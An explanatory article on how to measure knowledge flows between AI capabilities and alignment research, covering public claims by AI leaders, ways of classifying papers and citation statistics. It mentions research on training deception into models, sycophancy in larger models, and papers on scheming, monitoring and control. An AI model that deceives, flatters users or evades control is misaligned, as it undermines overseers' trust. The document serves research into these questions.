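# Measuring knowledge flows between AI capabilities research and alignment research

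## The two fields and the claims about how they depend on each other

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The same companies often do both. In 2023, several prominent people in AI took public positions on how much progress in alignment depends on progress in capabilities.

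How the two fields depend on each other matters for funding, because someone who pays for alignment research separately will want to know whether the results would have come anyway and whether the money also speeds up capabilities. It also affects the order in which technologies arrive, in particular whether methods for controlling a powerful AI system exist before the system does.

### What each field does

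A standard example of capabilities research is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published in 2020. They trained many language models (programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text) of different sizes, with different amounts of data and computing power. Prediction error fell smoothly as each of these three grew, so long as the other two were not in short supply. The error was proportional to N to the power of −0.076, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so doubling the parameters cut the error by about 5%. Developers could therefore estimate the gain from a larger model before paying to train it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's strategy, this work partly justified training GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released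 in 2020.

*Constitutional AI*, published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is an example of alignment research. The researchers wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without people having to label thousands of them. They wrote a short list of principles and had a language model answer provocative questions, criticise its own answers against one of the principles, and rewrite them. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

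Safety research includes alignment, but also robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (how a model works inside), evaluation, and safeguards against misuse. One example of robustness research is latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues studied in 2024. Ordinary adversarial training exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail, so it mainly protects against attacks the developers thought of. Casper's team instead disturbed the model's internal signals, which usually improved its resistance to kinds of attack not used in training. This is clearly safety research, but it is hard to call it alignment research, since one of the systems they tested was an image classifier, which has no user instructions to follow or ignore. Most datasets count safety research as a whole, so their figures can differ a good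 deal from the figures for alignment alone.

Anthropic's terms are slightly different and can mislead. It sorts its projects into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Despite its name, "alignment capabilities" means developing new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as Constitutional AI, while "alignment science" means finding out whether such training has worked. Anthropic also says that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up the field. Measurements based on published papers will therefore miss some of the knowledge that passes between the two groups inside a company.

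### What the rival claims say

Anthropic says a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. It offers four arguments. Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and properties change as models grow, because their main concern is future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. The company adds that access through a commercial interface is not enough for work on interpretability, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

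These arguments vary in how closely they tie safety research to the frontier. Some methods need a model above a certain size, but a model that was large enough in 2022 is still large enough after newer systems have overtaken it. The argument about near-human systems ties safety research to the frontier more closely, because researchers cannot study those systems until somebody builds them. The same Anthropic document also describes safety work that does not need the largest models. It reports successful interpretability work on small language models and a plan to train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, so that researchers could study those traits safely.

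Anthropic conceded that research done for the sake of safety might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on outdated systems. As an example of how it handled this trade-off, the company says it had a first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

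Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a looser claim in February 2023. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote of safety and capabilities that "it's a false dichotomy to talk about them separately", because the two are correlated in many ways, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In the next sentence he called it important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". These statements are in tension, because telling whether the ratio has risen requires measuring safety and capability progress separately. A correlation between them also does not show which one produces the other, if either does.

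Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on alignment, argued in TIME in March 2023 that capabilities were "vastly, vastly ahead of progress in AI alignment". He wrote that reaching the capabilities of that time had taken more than 60 years, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and scorned OpenAI's stated intention to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework".

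Yudkowsky's sentence and Anthropic's are compatible, though people often treat them as contradictory. Yudkowsky describes a gap, and alignment could lag far behind capabilities while still depending on them for each advance. They disagree about how much researchers can learn from the models they have. Anthropic's strategy relies on repeated experiment, with lessons from each generation of models carried over to the next. Yudkowsky answers that the first serious failure with superhuman AI kills everyone, so nobody would survive to learn from the most instructive mistake. If he is right, better access to today's frontier models helps alignment research less than Anthropic supposes, though it may still help.

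### How the positions have moved since 2023

Yudkowsky repeated the call for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. Anthropic's position has shifted more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

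On this view, alignment research still needs capable models, but that need is largely met once models reach a certain level. After that, researchers are short of time, and a more capable model does not give them more of it. The bacteria comparison also weakens part of the older case. If the best models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about the gravest risks, access to them was less useful for that purpose than Anthropic's 2023 statement implied.

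Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the company's theory of change "remains the same today". He thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need.

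Critics reply that a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Both sides now favour slowing down but disagree about how much alignment research a given amount of time will yield.

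### Knowledge flows and their channels

Testing these claims requires a definition of knowledge flow. Knowledge flows between fields when one field uses an idea, method, finding or tool that came from the other. This can happen through at least four channels.

Ideas are the most familiar thing to pass between the two fields. Scaling laws began as a way to predict how a model's performance grows with its size, and Anthropic later set out to build similar quantitative models of how dangerous tendencies vary with scale. Methods also pass between the fields. Constitutional AI, for example, uses reinforcement learning algorithms that other researchers developed to make systems better at games and other tasks.

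Researchers who move between the fields carry knowledge that no paper records. Members of Anthropic's founding team had worked on scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3 before they started a company devoted to safety. Researchers may still be moving in this direction. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's November essay as saying that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

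The last channel is the use of models as tools. OpenAI planned to have AI help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and later to have it suggest new alignment techniques. The same tools are useful for capabilities research, and Anthropic has begun to treat the two uses differently. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. The restriction, as Lotz describes it, does not cover alignment research, so alignment researchers could use each new model two weeks earlier.

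A flow shows that researchers used something, but they may have used it because it was convenient. Capability dependence is a stricter idea. It is the extent to which a safety result was out of reach without a more capable model, so establishing it requires an account of what would have happened without that model.

### Four possible structures

Flows between the fields could form any of four patterns, and a real example exists for each.

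Alignment research may depend on capabilities research. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 sets of questions for testing the behaviour of other language models. They found, among other things, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The method required models that could write sensible questions, and capabilities research had produced those models.

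Capabilities research may draw on alignment research. The best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is disputed. A less familiar example comes from scalable oversight, the part of alignment research that studies how to supervise systems whose work people struggle to check. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise the output of other models, and these critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. A developer can use such models to catch misbehaviour or to improve a product by correcting its training data.

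Each field may draw on the other, as happened with Constitutional AI. The method needs a model good enough to criticise its own answers, and capabilities research supplied such a model. The method in turn reduced the need for human feedback, and Anthropic, which developed the method, lists this reduction among the early signs of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

The two fields may instead draw on a common source. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how much a result would change if one observation counted for slightly more or less. Anthropic uses them to study how language models generalise, aiming to trace a worrying output back to the training text behind it. Other researchers have adapted the same calculation to choose training data that improves a model's performance. Both lines of work can therefore advance at the same time without either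 using the other's results.

Altman's observation that safety and capabilities are correlated fits all four patterns, but the effect of a slowdown in capabilities research would differ between them. Alignment research would also slow where it draws on capabilities research, but could continue much as before where both fields draw on statistics.

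## Deciding which papers count as alignment and which as capabilities

Measuring knowledge flows between alignment and capabilities research requires first deciding which papers belong to which field, and no catalogue sorts them this way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI safety as a "fuzzy catch-all" for many problems and approaches. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety.

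Researchers have separated alignment papers from capabilities papers in four ways: by the authors' motive, by topic, by a language model's classification of the abstract, and by the work's effect on AI systems. The counts differ widely, and some papers are safety research under one method and capabilities research under another.

### Sorting by motive

A bibliographic database first released in 2020 covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its compilers included a paper if it was motivated by concern about such AI and contributed something substantive on the problem. They left a paper out if its authors would probably have written it without that concern. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formal research produced since 2016 by 17 safety-focused organisations, and found about 360 items.

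Under this rule, the field includes only work that would not exist without safety concerns, so anyone who uses the database to ask whether safety research would have happened anyway has already assumed part of the answer.

Motives are also hard to judge from outside, and when a paper doesn't state its motive, compilers can easily go by the authors' employer instead. A machine learning researcher complained that the database listed DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness fairly completely but left out university work on almost identical topics, including a paper that some of the DeepMind papers had built on. One of the compilers replied that, to be consistent, he would remove most of the DeepMind papers.

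In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) applied a less strict version of the test. They searched two scholarly databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which gave 2,666 papers, and found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after screening. Among other criteria, they excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. Many authors can meet that condition without considering transformative AI, and the largest group of papers in the final set deals with noise and outliers in data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh enlarged the collection to 1,780 papers for their 2026 study, mainly by adding work from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers.

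### Sorting by topic

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research trends, identifies AI safety research by its subject, regardless of motive. Research counts if it is mainly about making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring, and testing. It normally excludes general gains in accuracy or efficiency, research agendas, and most work on privacy. ETO made the definition broad to cover most plausible meanings of "AI safety".

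ETO's *Documentation* describes how staff, who could not read millions of articles, trained a classifier to imitate their judgement. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which matched keywords, phrases or dates, and used them to label a larger collection that included 15,000 articles nobody had marked. They trained a statistical model on those rough labels.

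In a held-out test set, 73.1% of the articles the model labelled as safety research were safety research (precision), and the model found 79.8% of all the safety articles (recall). Trained people applying the same definition disagreed on one article in four, so better software could remove only some of these errors.

CSET used another topic-based method in an earlier brief. It started with clusters of papers linked by citations and looked for those about robustness, interpretability or reward learning (having a system learn what its objective should be). This is a reasonable way to map a field but a poor way to measure citations between fields, because the clustering groups papers that cite each other heavily, which makes citations between clusters scarce.

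### Having a language model read the abstracts

A July 2026 survey covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety in the sense of misalignment and risks from frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

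| Year | Safety share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, the last of the three to meet each year, and still has the most safety papers.

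The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour) with 286, safeguards with 199 and scalable oversight with 164. The other subfields are small. They include 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring, 34 on scheming and deception, and only nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

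A rough estimate for alignment alone is 696 papers, the total for six of these subfields: alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations (27 papers on the theory of rational agents), control, and model organisms (five papers on models deliberately given a bad trait). That is 30% of the safety papers and about 1.2% of all the papers the conferences accepted. Including interpretability would nearly double the total, to 1,353.

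The compilers publish their instructions to the model and its reasoning on every paper, but their summary gives no precision or recall. In their table, the model labelled only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly labelled at most 0.33% of that year's non-safety papers. At the same rate, fewer than 40 of the 999 papers it labelled in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may have risen since 2019, because words such as "alignment" have become common in papers about making products work better. Even so, it would have to have risen a great deal for false positives to account for most of the growth in labelled papers.

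### Sorting by effect

A paper can be motivated by safety, and say so in its abstract, while its main result is a more capable model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) therefore recommends measuring how any new method affects both its safety goal, such as resistance to attack, and general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet or scores in Atari games. A method that improves safety and leaves capability roughly unchanged clearly counts as safety research. If capability also rises, the work has a capabilities externality, an unintended gain in capability, and any equally capable model might have shown the same safety gain.

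Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate also tend to be better at this. But some methods improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count only these as shifting the balance towards safety.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a test for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models. They used 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capabilities score was the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation in these scores. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on capabilities and their ranking on each safety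 benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

Benchmarks for alignment with human preferences did not separate alignment from capabilities well. MT-Bench, which scores conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The correlation for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, was 81.2%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Other safety benchmarks had quite different results. On a test of sycophancy, or repeating a user's opinions back, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to do worse.

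These results are good evidence that a rising score on a preference benchmark does not establish progress in safety. They are weaker evidence about individual papers, because Ren and colleagues compared finished models and did not measure what any single method added. They give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answers. Across language models it correlates with accuracy at 95.5%, but it can still isolate improvements in calibration when researchers compare several techniques on one model. A paper that reports Brier scores could therefore be real safety research or a capability gain under another name, depending on which comparison it reports.

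A broader objection is that nobody can reliably sort research by its impact. Important results often connect several subfields, and the connections become visible only later. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most current safety work as useless or harmful, while others defend it. Much machine learning research also has little to do with either field, because it improves performance on a narrow application and will probably not generalise far.

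The objection is a good reason not to use effects to label an entire literature, since few papers report both measurements and later uses are unknown at publication, but it is less persuasive against asking authors to measure both. An alternative is to place papers on a spectrum, rather than in two categories, according to how researchers work. Researchers nearer the alignment end study a model's worst behaviour rather than its average performance, and try to understand its internal reasoning rather than only adjust its outputs. Most machine learning falls outside this spectrum, and none of the large counts uses it.

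### Why the counts cannot be compared

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, or about 2% of all AI research, and says their number grew 312% over the period. The conference survey reports 2,328 papers and a share that reached 8.3%. These figures suggest that ETO found about twenty times as many safety papers as the survey, but that they made up a much smaller share of research.

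The puzzle is partly due to dates, because ETO's figures stop in 2023, before the steepest growth at the conferences. For 2019–2023, 215 of the 22,661 papers in the conference survey were safety papers, slightly under 1%. So over nearly the same years, the broad definition gives about twice the share that the narrow one does. ETO's Almanac page on AI safety has newer data, listing 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024. These are 21% of the safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000.

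The shares also have very different denominators. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, more than twenty times the number of papers in the conference survey. Many of these articles apply AI to other subjects. Medical applications alone make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A study that treats everything outside safety as capabilities research will count a paper on reading X-rays with AI as a capabilities paper, and a safety paper's citation of it as a link between the two fields.

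The number of alignment papers a study finds depends as much on which sources it covers as on how it defines alignment. For 2019, the motive-based database holds 92 formal papers on technical safety, while the conference survey found nine, because the database also covers journals, other conferences and unreviewed manuscripts. Much alignment research never becomes a formal paper. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Neither ETO nor the conference survey counts forum posts.

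Growth rates are also hard to compare. ETO's 312% growth means the yearly number of articles roughly quadrupled in five years. The conference count rose more than a hundredfold in seven years, but it started from nine papers in 2019, so three more or fewer that year would change the factor by a quarter or more. Safety research has clearly grown much faster than the rest of machine learning at these conferences, but its size depends on how it is defined.

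### Four hard cases

The table applies each rule's published criteria to four kinds of paper. The entries are not labels that the compilers gave to particular papers.

| Subject of the paper | Motive (2020 database) | Topic (ETO) | Abstract (2026 survey) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model on human preferences | Depends on why the authors wrote it | Safety | Probably safety | Largely capabilities |
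| Protecting an image classifier from adversarial inputs | Usually left out | Safety | Safety or reliability | Safety, if general capability does not rise |
| Tracing a computation inside a language model | Depends on why the authors wrote it | Safety | Probably safety | Unclear until somebody uses the method |
| Predicting a model's error from its size | Left out | Left out | Probably capabilities | Capabilities |

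The rules disagree most about learning from human preferences. ETO's list of safety topics includes alignment with human intentions, though a paper that rests its case on benchmark gains is less likely to qualify. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across tasks such as summarising and coding can amount to making a model more intelligent. They would rather see researchers model lasting human values. Much of this large and heavily used body of work therefore counts as safety under ETO's rules but as capabilities under the effect test, which changes the field recorded as the source of knowledge whenever another paper cites it.

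Adversarial robustness raises the question of whether a safety paper is also an alignment paper. The motive-based database does not include all papers on adversarial examples, because many are motivated by concern about capabilities or near-term safety. ETO explicitly includes the subject. Work on the adversarial robustness of image classifiers is safety research but not alignment research, so its citations of capabilities papers are not evidence of how far alignment depends on capabilities.

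Whether an interpretability paper counts as alignment depends a lot on its vocabulary. The conference survey has a separate class for explainability, so a language model had to decide from the abstract whether an attempt to understand a neural network belonged there or in AI safety. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers, so a modest shift in that boundary would change the total noticeably. The effect test is of little help because researchers can use knowledge of a model's internals to look for deception or to steer the model towards better performance, and the original paper may do neither.

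Scaling laws are the easiest case to classify. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) was written partly by people who later founded Anthropic, but a safety motive alone would not have qualified it for the motive-based database, which also requires substantive content on safety. A later paper that fits the same kind of curve to a dangerous tendency counts as safety research, and its citation of the 2020 paper is a real flow of method from capabilities to safety.

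### How sorting errors create false flows

Suppose a classifier sorts 100,000 papers, of which 5,000 are safety papers. It correctly labels 80% of those, or 4,000, but also labels 3% of the other 95,000, or 2,850, as safety papers. Of the 6,850 papers it labels as safety research, 42% are not. This share is so high, despite the 3% error rate, because there are 19 other papers for every safety paper.

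ETO reports a precision of 73.1%, but precision could be higher or lower across its whole collection. Its published scores imply that about 31% of the articles in the checking set were safety articles, compared with 2% in AI research as a whole, and that the model wrongly labelled about 13% of the others as safety. The model cannot be making errors at that rate across the collection, since it labels only about 2% of all AI articles as safety. The checking set probably held many borderline articles.

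An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the estimated size of the field. In the example, subtracting 3% of 100,000 from 6,850 and dividing by 0.77 (80% minus 3%) gives the true 5,000. But this does not identify which papers were mislabelled, so it cannot correct a count of citations between fields.

To see the effect on citations, suppose that safety papers and other papers each cite only their own group, so the true flow between them is zero. Suppose also that every paper has the same number of references, spread evenly over its group. Because the classifier missed some safety papers, 20% of the references in the 4,000 correctly labelled safety papers appear to leave the field, as do 97% of the references in the 2,850 papers wrongly labelled as safety. Altogether, 52% of the references from papers labelled as safety appear to go to other research, and nearly 4% of the references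 from papers labelled as other research appear to go to safety.

Random errors in classifying papers pull the results towards the pattern expected if papers cited each other without regard to field. Because these errors can only make the fields look less separate than they are, a finding that the fields cite each other less than their sizes would predict is more reliable than a finding that a great deal of knowledge passes between them.

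Classification errors cluster where the two fields meet. Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite. It scored 0.75, meaning that, given one paper of each kind, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. It easily rejected papers on quantum physics. Some of the apparent errors may be alignment papers missing from the original collection, but the result is still a concern because a classifier is most likely to confuse the papers on either end of a cross-field citation. This confusion can also hide a real flow. If the classifier labels a capabilities paper as alignment because alignment researchers use its vocabulary, their citations of it won't be counted as citations between fields.

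The same errors affect counts of people. If a classifier wrongly labels 3% of non-safety papers as safety, and its errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of mislabeling at least one paper by a researcher who has written 20, none of them on safety. That researcher would then seem to have worked in both fields. Requiring two safety papers before counting someone as active in safety cuts the chance of this to 12%.

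## Citation flows: how they are computed and what they have shown

Once each paper has a label, an analyst can count how often papers in one field cite papers in the other. The raw counts depend heavily on each field's size and growth rate, so two analysts with the same data can disagree about which field draws more on the other because they corrected for different things.

### From labelled papers to a matrix

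When an alignment paper cites a capabilities paper, knowledge has passed from capabilities to alignment, in the opposite direction to the citation. In *Analyzing the Directionality of Citations in the Map of Science*, CSET likens this flow to trade, with authors importing information from earlier papers and exporting it to later ones. CSET counted imports and exports for clusters of related papers. Exports from a cluster on the design of neural networks rose sharply in 2017 and far exceeded the number of papers in the cluster. A cluster on classifying hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, always had more imports than exports.

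Counting citations within and between two fields gives four counts, which fit in a two-by-two matrix with the citing field in the rows and the cited field in the columns. The analyst usually leaves out references to work outside both fields, such as a statistics textbook. Dividing a count by its row total gives the citation share, the fraction of the citing field's counted references that go to the cited field.

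A large field attracts more references simply because it has more papers to cite. To correct for this, the analyst works out what would happen if authors chose references at random, without regard to field. Each field would then receive references in proportion to its number of papers. The size-adjusted citation ratio compares the real share with that expectation:

ratio for field A citing field B = (share of A's references that go to B) ÷ (B's share of all papers)

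A ratio of 1 means that A cites B as often as B's size predicts, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as often. Authors do not choose their citations at random, so a ratio below 1 is normal between fields and does not by itself mean that the fields ignore each other.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 5,000 alignment papers and 95,000 capabilities papers, and each has 40 references to papers in the two fields. In alignment papers, 60% of these references are to capabilities papers, and in capabilities papers, 2% are to alignment papers.

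| Citing papers | References to alignment | References to capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 80,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Capabilities | 76,000 | 3,724,000 | 3,800,000 |

The same matrix yields four quite different comparisons.

| Figure | Alignment citing capabilities | Capabilities citing alignment | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation share | 60% | 2% | How much of what a field cites comes from the other? |
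| Total citations | 120,000 | 76,000 | How many citations cross in each direction? |
| Citations per cited paper | 1.3 | 15.2 | How often does the other field cite an average paper? |
| Size-adjusted ratio | 0.63 | 0.40 | Do authors cite the other field less than its size predicts? |

If authors ignored field when choosing references, 95% of the references in alignment papers would go to capabilities papers, and 5% of those in capabilities papers would go to alignment papers. The shares would then differ by 19 to 1, so the observed gap of 30 to 1 is weaker evidence than it appears that alignment depends on capabilities far more than the reverse.

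If authors chose their citations at random, 190,000 would cross in each direction. In fact, alignment authors cite capabilities papers 120,000 times, and capabilities authors cite alignment papers 76,000 times. Dividing these totals by 190,000 gives size-adjusted ratios of 0.63 and 0.40. Both groups cite the other field less than its size predicts, and the shortfall is larger for capabilities authors.

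The figures per cited paper show the opposite pattern, because 95,000 capabilities papers are citing only 5,000 alignment papers. These figures are the best starting point for a funder who worries that alignment research speeds up capabilities, since they come closest to measuring how much use capabilities researchers make of one more alignment paper. The 60% share is a better starting point for judging whether alignment research would stall without new capabilities research.

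Comparing 0.63 with 0.40 can also mislead, because the two ratios have different maximums. If alignment papers sent all their references to capabilities, their ratio would be only 1.05 (100% divided by 95%), whereas the ratio for capabilities papers could reach 20. An odds ratio avoids this problem. For an alignment paper, the odds that a reference goes to alignment are 80,000 to 120,000, or 0.67. For a capabilities paper, they are 76,000 to 3,724,000, or 0.02. The first is about 33 times the second, which is a good measure of how separate the fields are. The odds ratio cannot show which field draws more on the other, because it is the same whichever field's references are used as the baseline.

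### Allowing for the age of papers

Authors can cite only existing work, so citation counts should be adjusted for the number of papers a field had when they were writing. For a fast-growing field, this can be much smaller than the current number. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the July 2026 survey of three machine learning conferences, safety papers make up 8.3% of those accepted in 2026 but only 3.0% of those accepted from 2019 to 2025. If a 2026 capabilities paper sends 3% of its references within this collection to safety papers, dividing by 8.3% gives a ratio of 0.36, which wrongly suggests that its authors avoided safety research. Dividing by 3.0% gives a ratio of 1, which means that the paper cites safety research in proportion to its share of the earlier papers.

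The same correction can reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose alignment papers made up 5% of all papers but only 3% of those that authors could have cited. The ratio for alignment papers citing capabilities barely changes, from 0.63 to 0.62. The ratio for capabilities papers citing alignment rises from 0.40 to 0.67, so capabilities authors now appear slightly more open to the other field than alignment authors do.

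A careful analyst would calculate the expected share separately for each year of citing papers and count references to older work as well as recent work. *Citation Amnesia* (2024), a study of citation ages across academic fields, reports that the work researchers cite from their own field is often newer than the work they cite from other fields. A count limited to work from the last few years could therefore miss a good part of the flow between fields.

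### Telling passing citations from influential ones

A paper may cite another because it builds on the other's method, or only to show that its authors know the literature. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, tries to separate these cases automatically by labeling citations by purpose (background, use of a method, or comparison of results) and marking some as highly influential on the citing paper. An analyst can then build a second matrix from the influential citations alone and see whether the pattern changes.

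Finer labels are possible but less reliable. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) linked papers by type of relation, such as extending a method, addressing a stated limitation or disputing a claim. It inferred many of these links from text similarity, so not all of them are real citations. Three people checked 300 of the links, and the majority agreed with the label for 79.9%. For disputes the figure was 63%, largely because phrases such as "in contrast to" usually introduce a difference in method, not a disagreement. These errors add to any errors in assigning papers to fields.

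### What neighbouring fields show

Searches in December 2026 found no published count of citations in both directions between alignment and capabilities research. Kirchner and colleagues collected some of the citations in one direction. The 707 alignment papers in their preprint collection cited 1,679 preprints outside it. This figure counts each cited preprint once, whether one alignment paper cited it or fifty did, so it cannot be used to calculate a citation share.

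Some of the labels and maps needed for a proper citation count already exist. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides its labels and suggests citation flow as future work. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found eight clusters with 15,197 papers but did not count citations between these and other clusters. They warn that some research on learning a system's objective may sit inside ordinary reinforcement learning clusters, where a count would treat it as capabilities research. Draux, in *Fragmentation of AI research*, mapped citations among 172 fields of research for 2014–2023, but none of the fields is AI safety.

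Citation counts for other pairs of fields give at least some idea of what is normal. Muntakim and colleagues compared machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Alongside their inferred links, they extracted 138,049 real citations among papers from these fields and calculated size-adjusted ratios for 2022–2024. Each field cited itself about twice as often as its size predicts (1.99 for NLP, 2.26 for machine learning and 2.12 for vision). Machine learning papers cited vision papers 0.65 times as often as predicted and NLP papers 0.38 times as often. Vision papers cited NLP papers only 0.11 times as often as predicted.

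These communities train similar kinds of neural network, yet their researchers still mostly cite their own field. Ratios of 0.4 to 0.6 between alignment and capabilities, as in the invented example, would therefore be unremarkable. The exception is that vision papers cited machine learning at a ratio of 1.12, slightly more than the field's size predicts, although the text of the study describes every cross-field pair as below chance. Vision researchers draw on general machine learning methods more than machine learning researchers draw on vision, and alignment researchers could likewise draw on capabilities work more than the reverse. The comparison is rough because the machine learning papers all came from one conference, NeurIPS, and the median paper cited only four others in the collection, so most references were not counted.

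Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, applied a different measure to about 77,000 NLP papers, 3.1 million citations from them and 1.8 million citations to them. For each of 23 broad fields, they took the share of NLP's citations that went to the field and subtracted the average share that all 23 fields gave it. Psychology was NLP's third most cited field outside computer science, but its 2.6% share of NLP's citations was still 5 percentage points below the average. The share of NLP's citations that went to computer science was 73.9 points above the average.

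Other fields that use AI, such as robotics and medical imaging, may be a better baseline for alignment than random choice. If papers in all these fields direct about 60% of their references to capabilities research, we would learn little about alignment in particular from that figure.

Wahle and colleagues also found that the share of NLP papers' citations going to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. This may be partly because a larger field offers more to cite. Alignment research is growing quickly too, so the share of its references that go to capabilities research may fall even if alignment researchers rely on that research as much as ever. The size-adjusted ratio accounts for growth, so it would help to distinguish this effect from a change in reliance.

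### How interpretability research has influenced language technology

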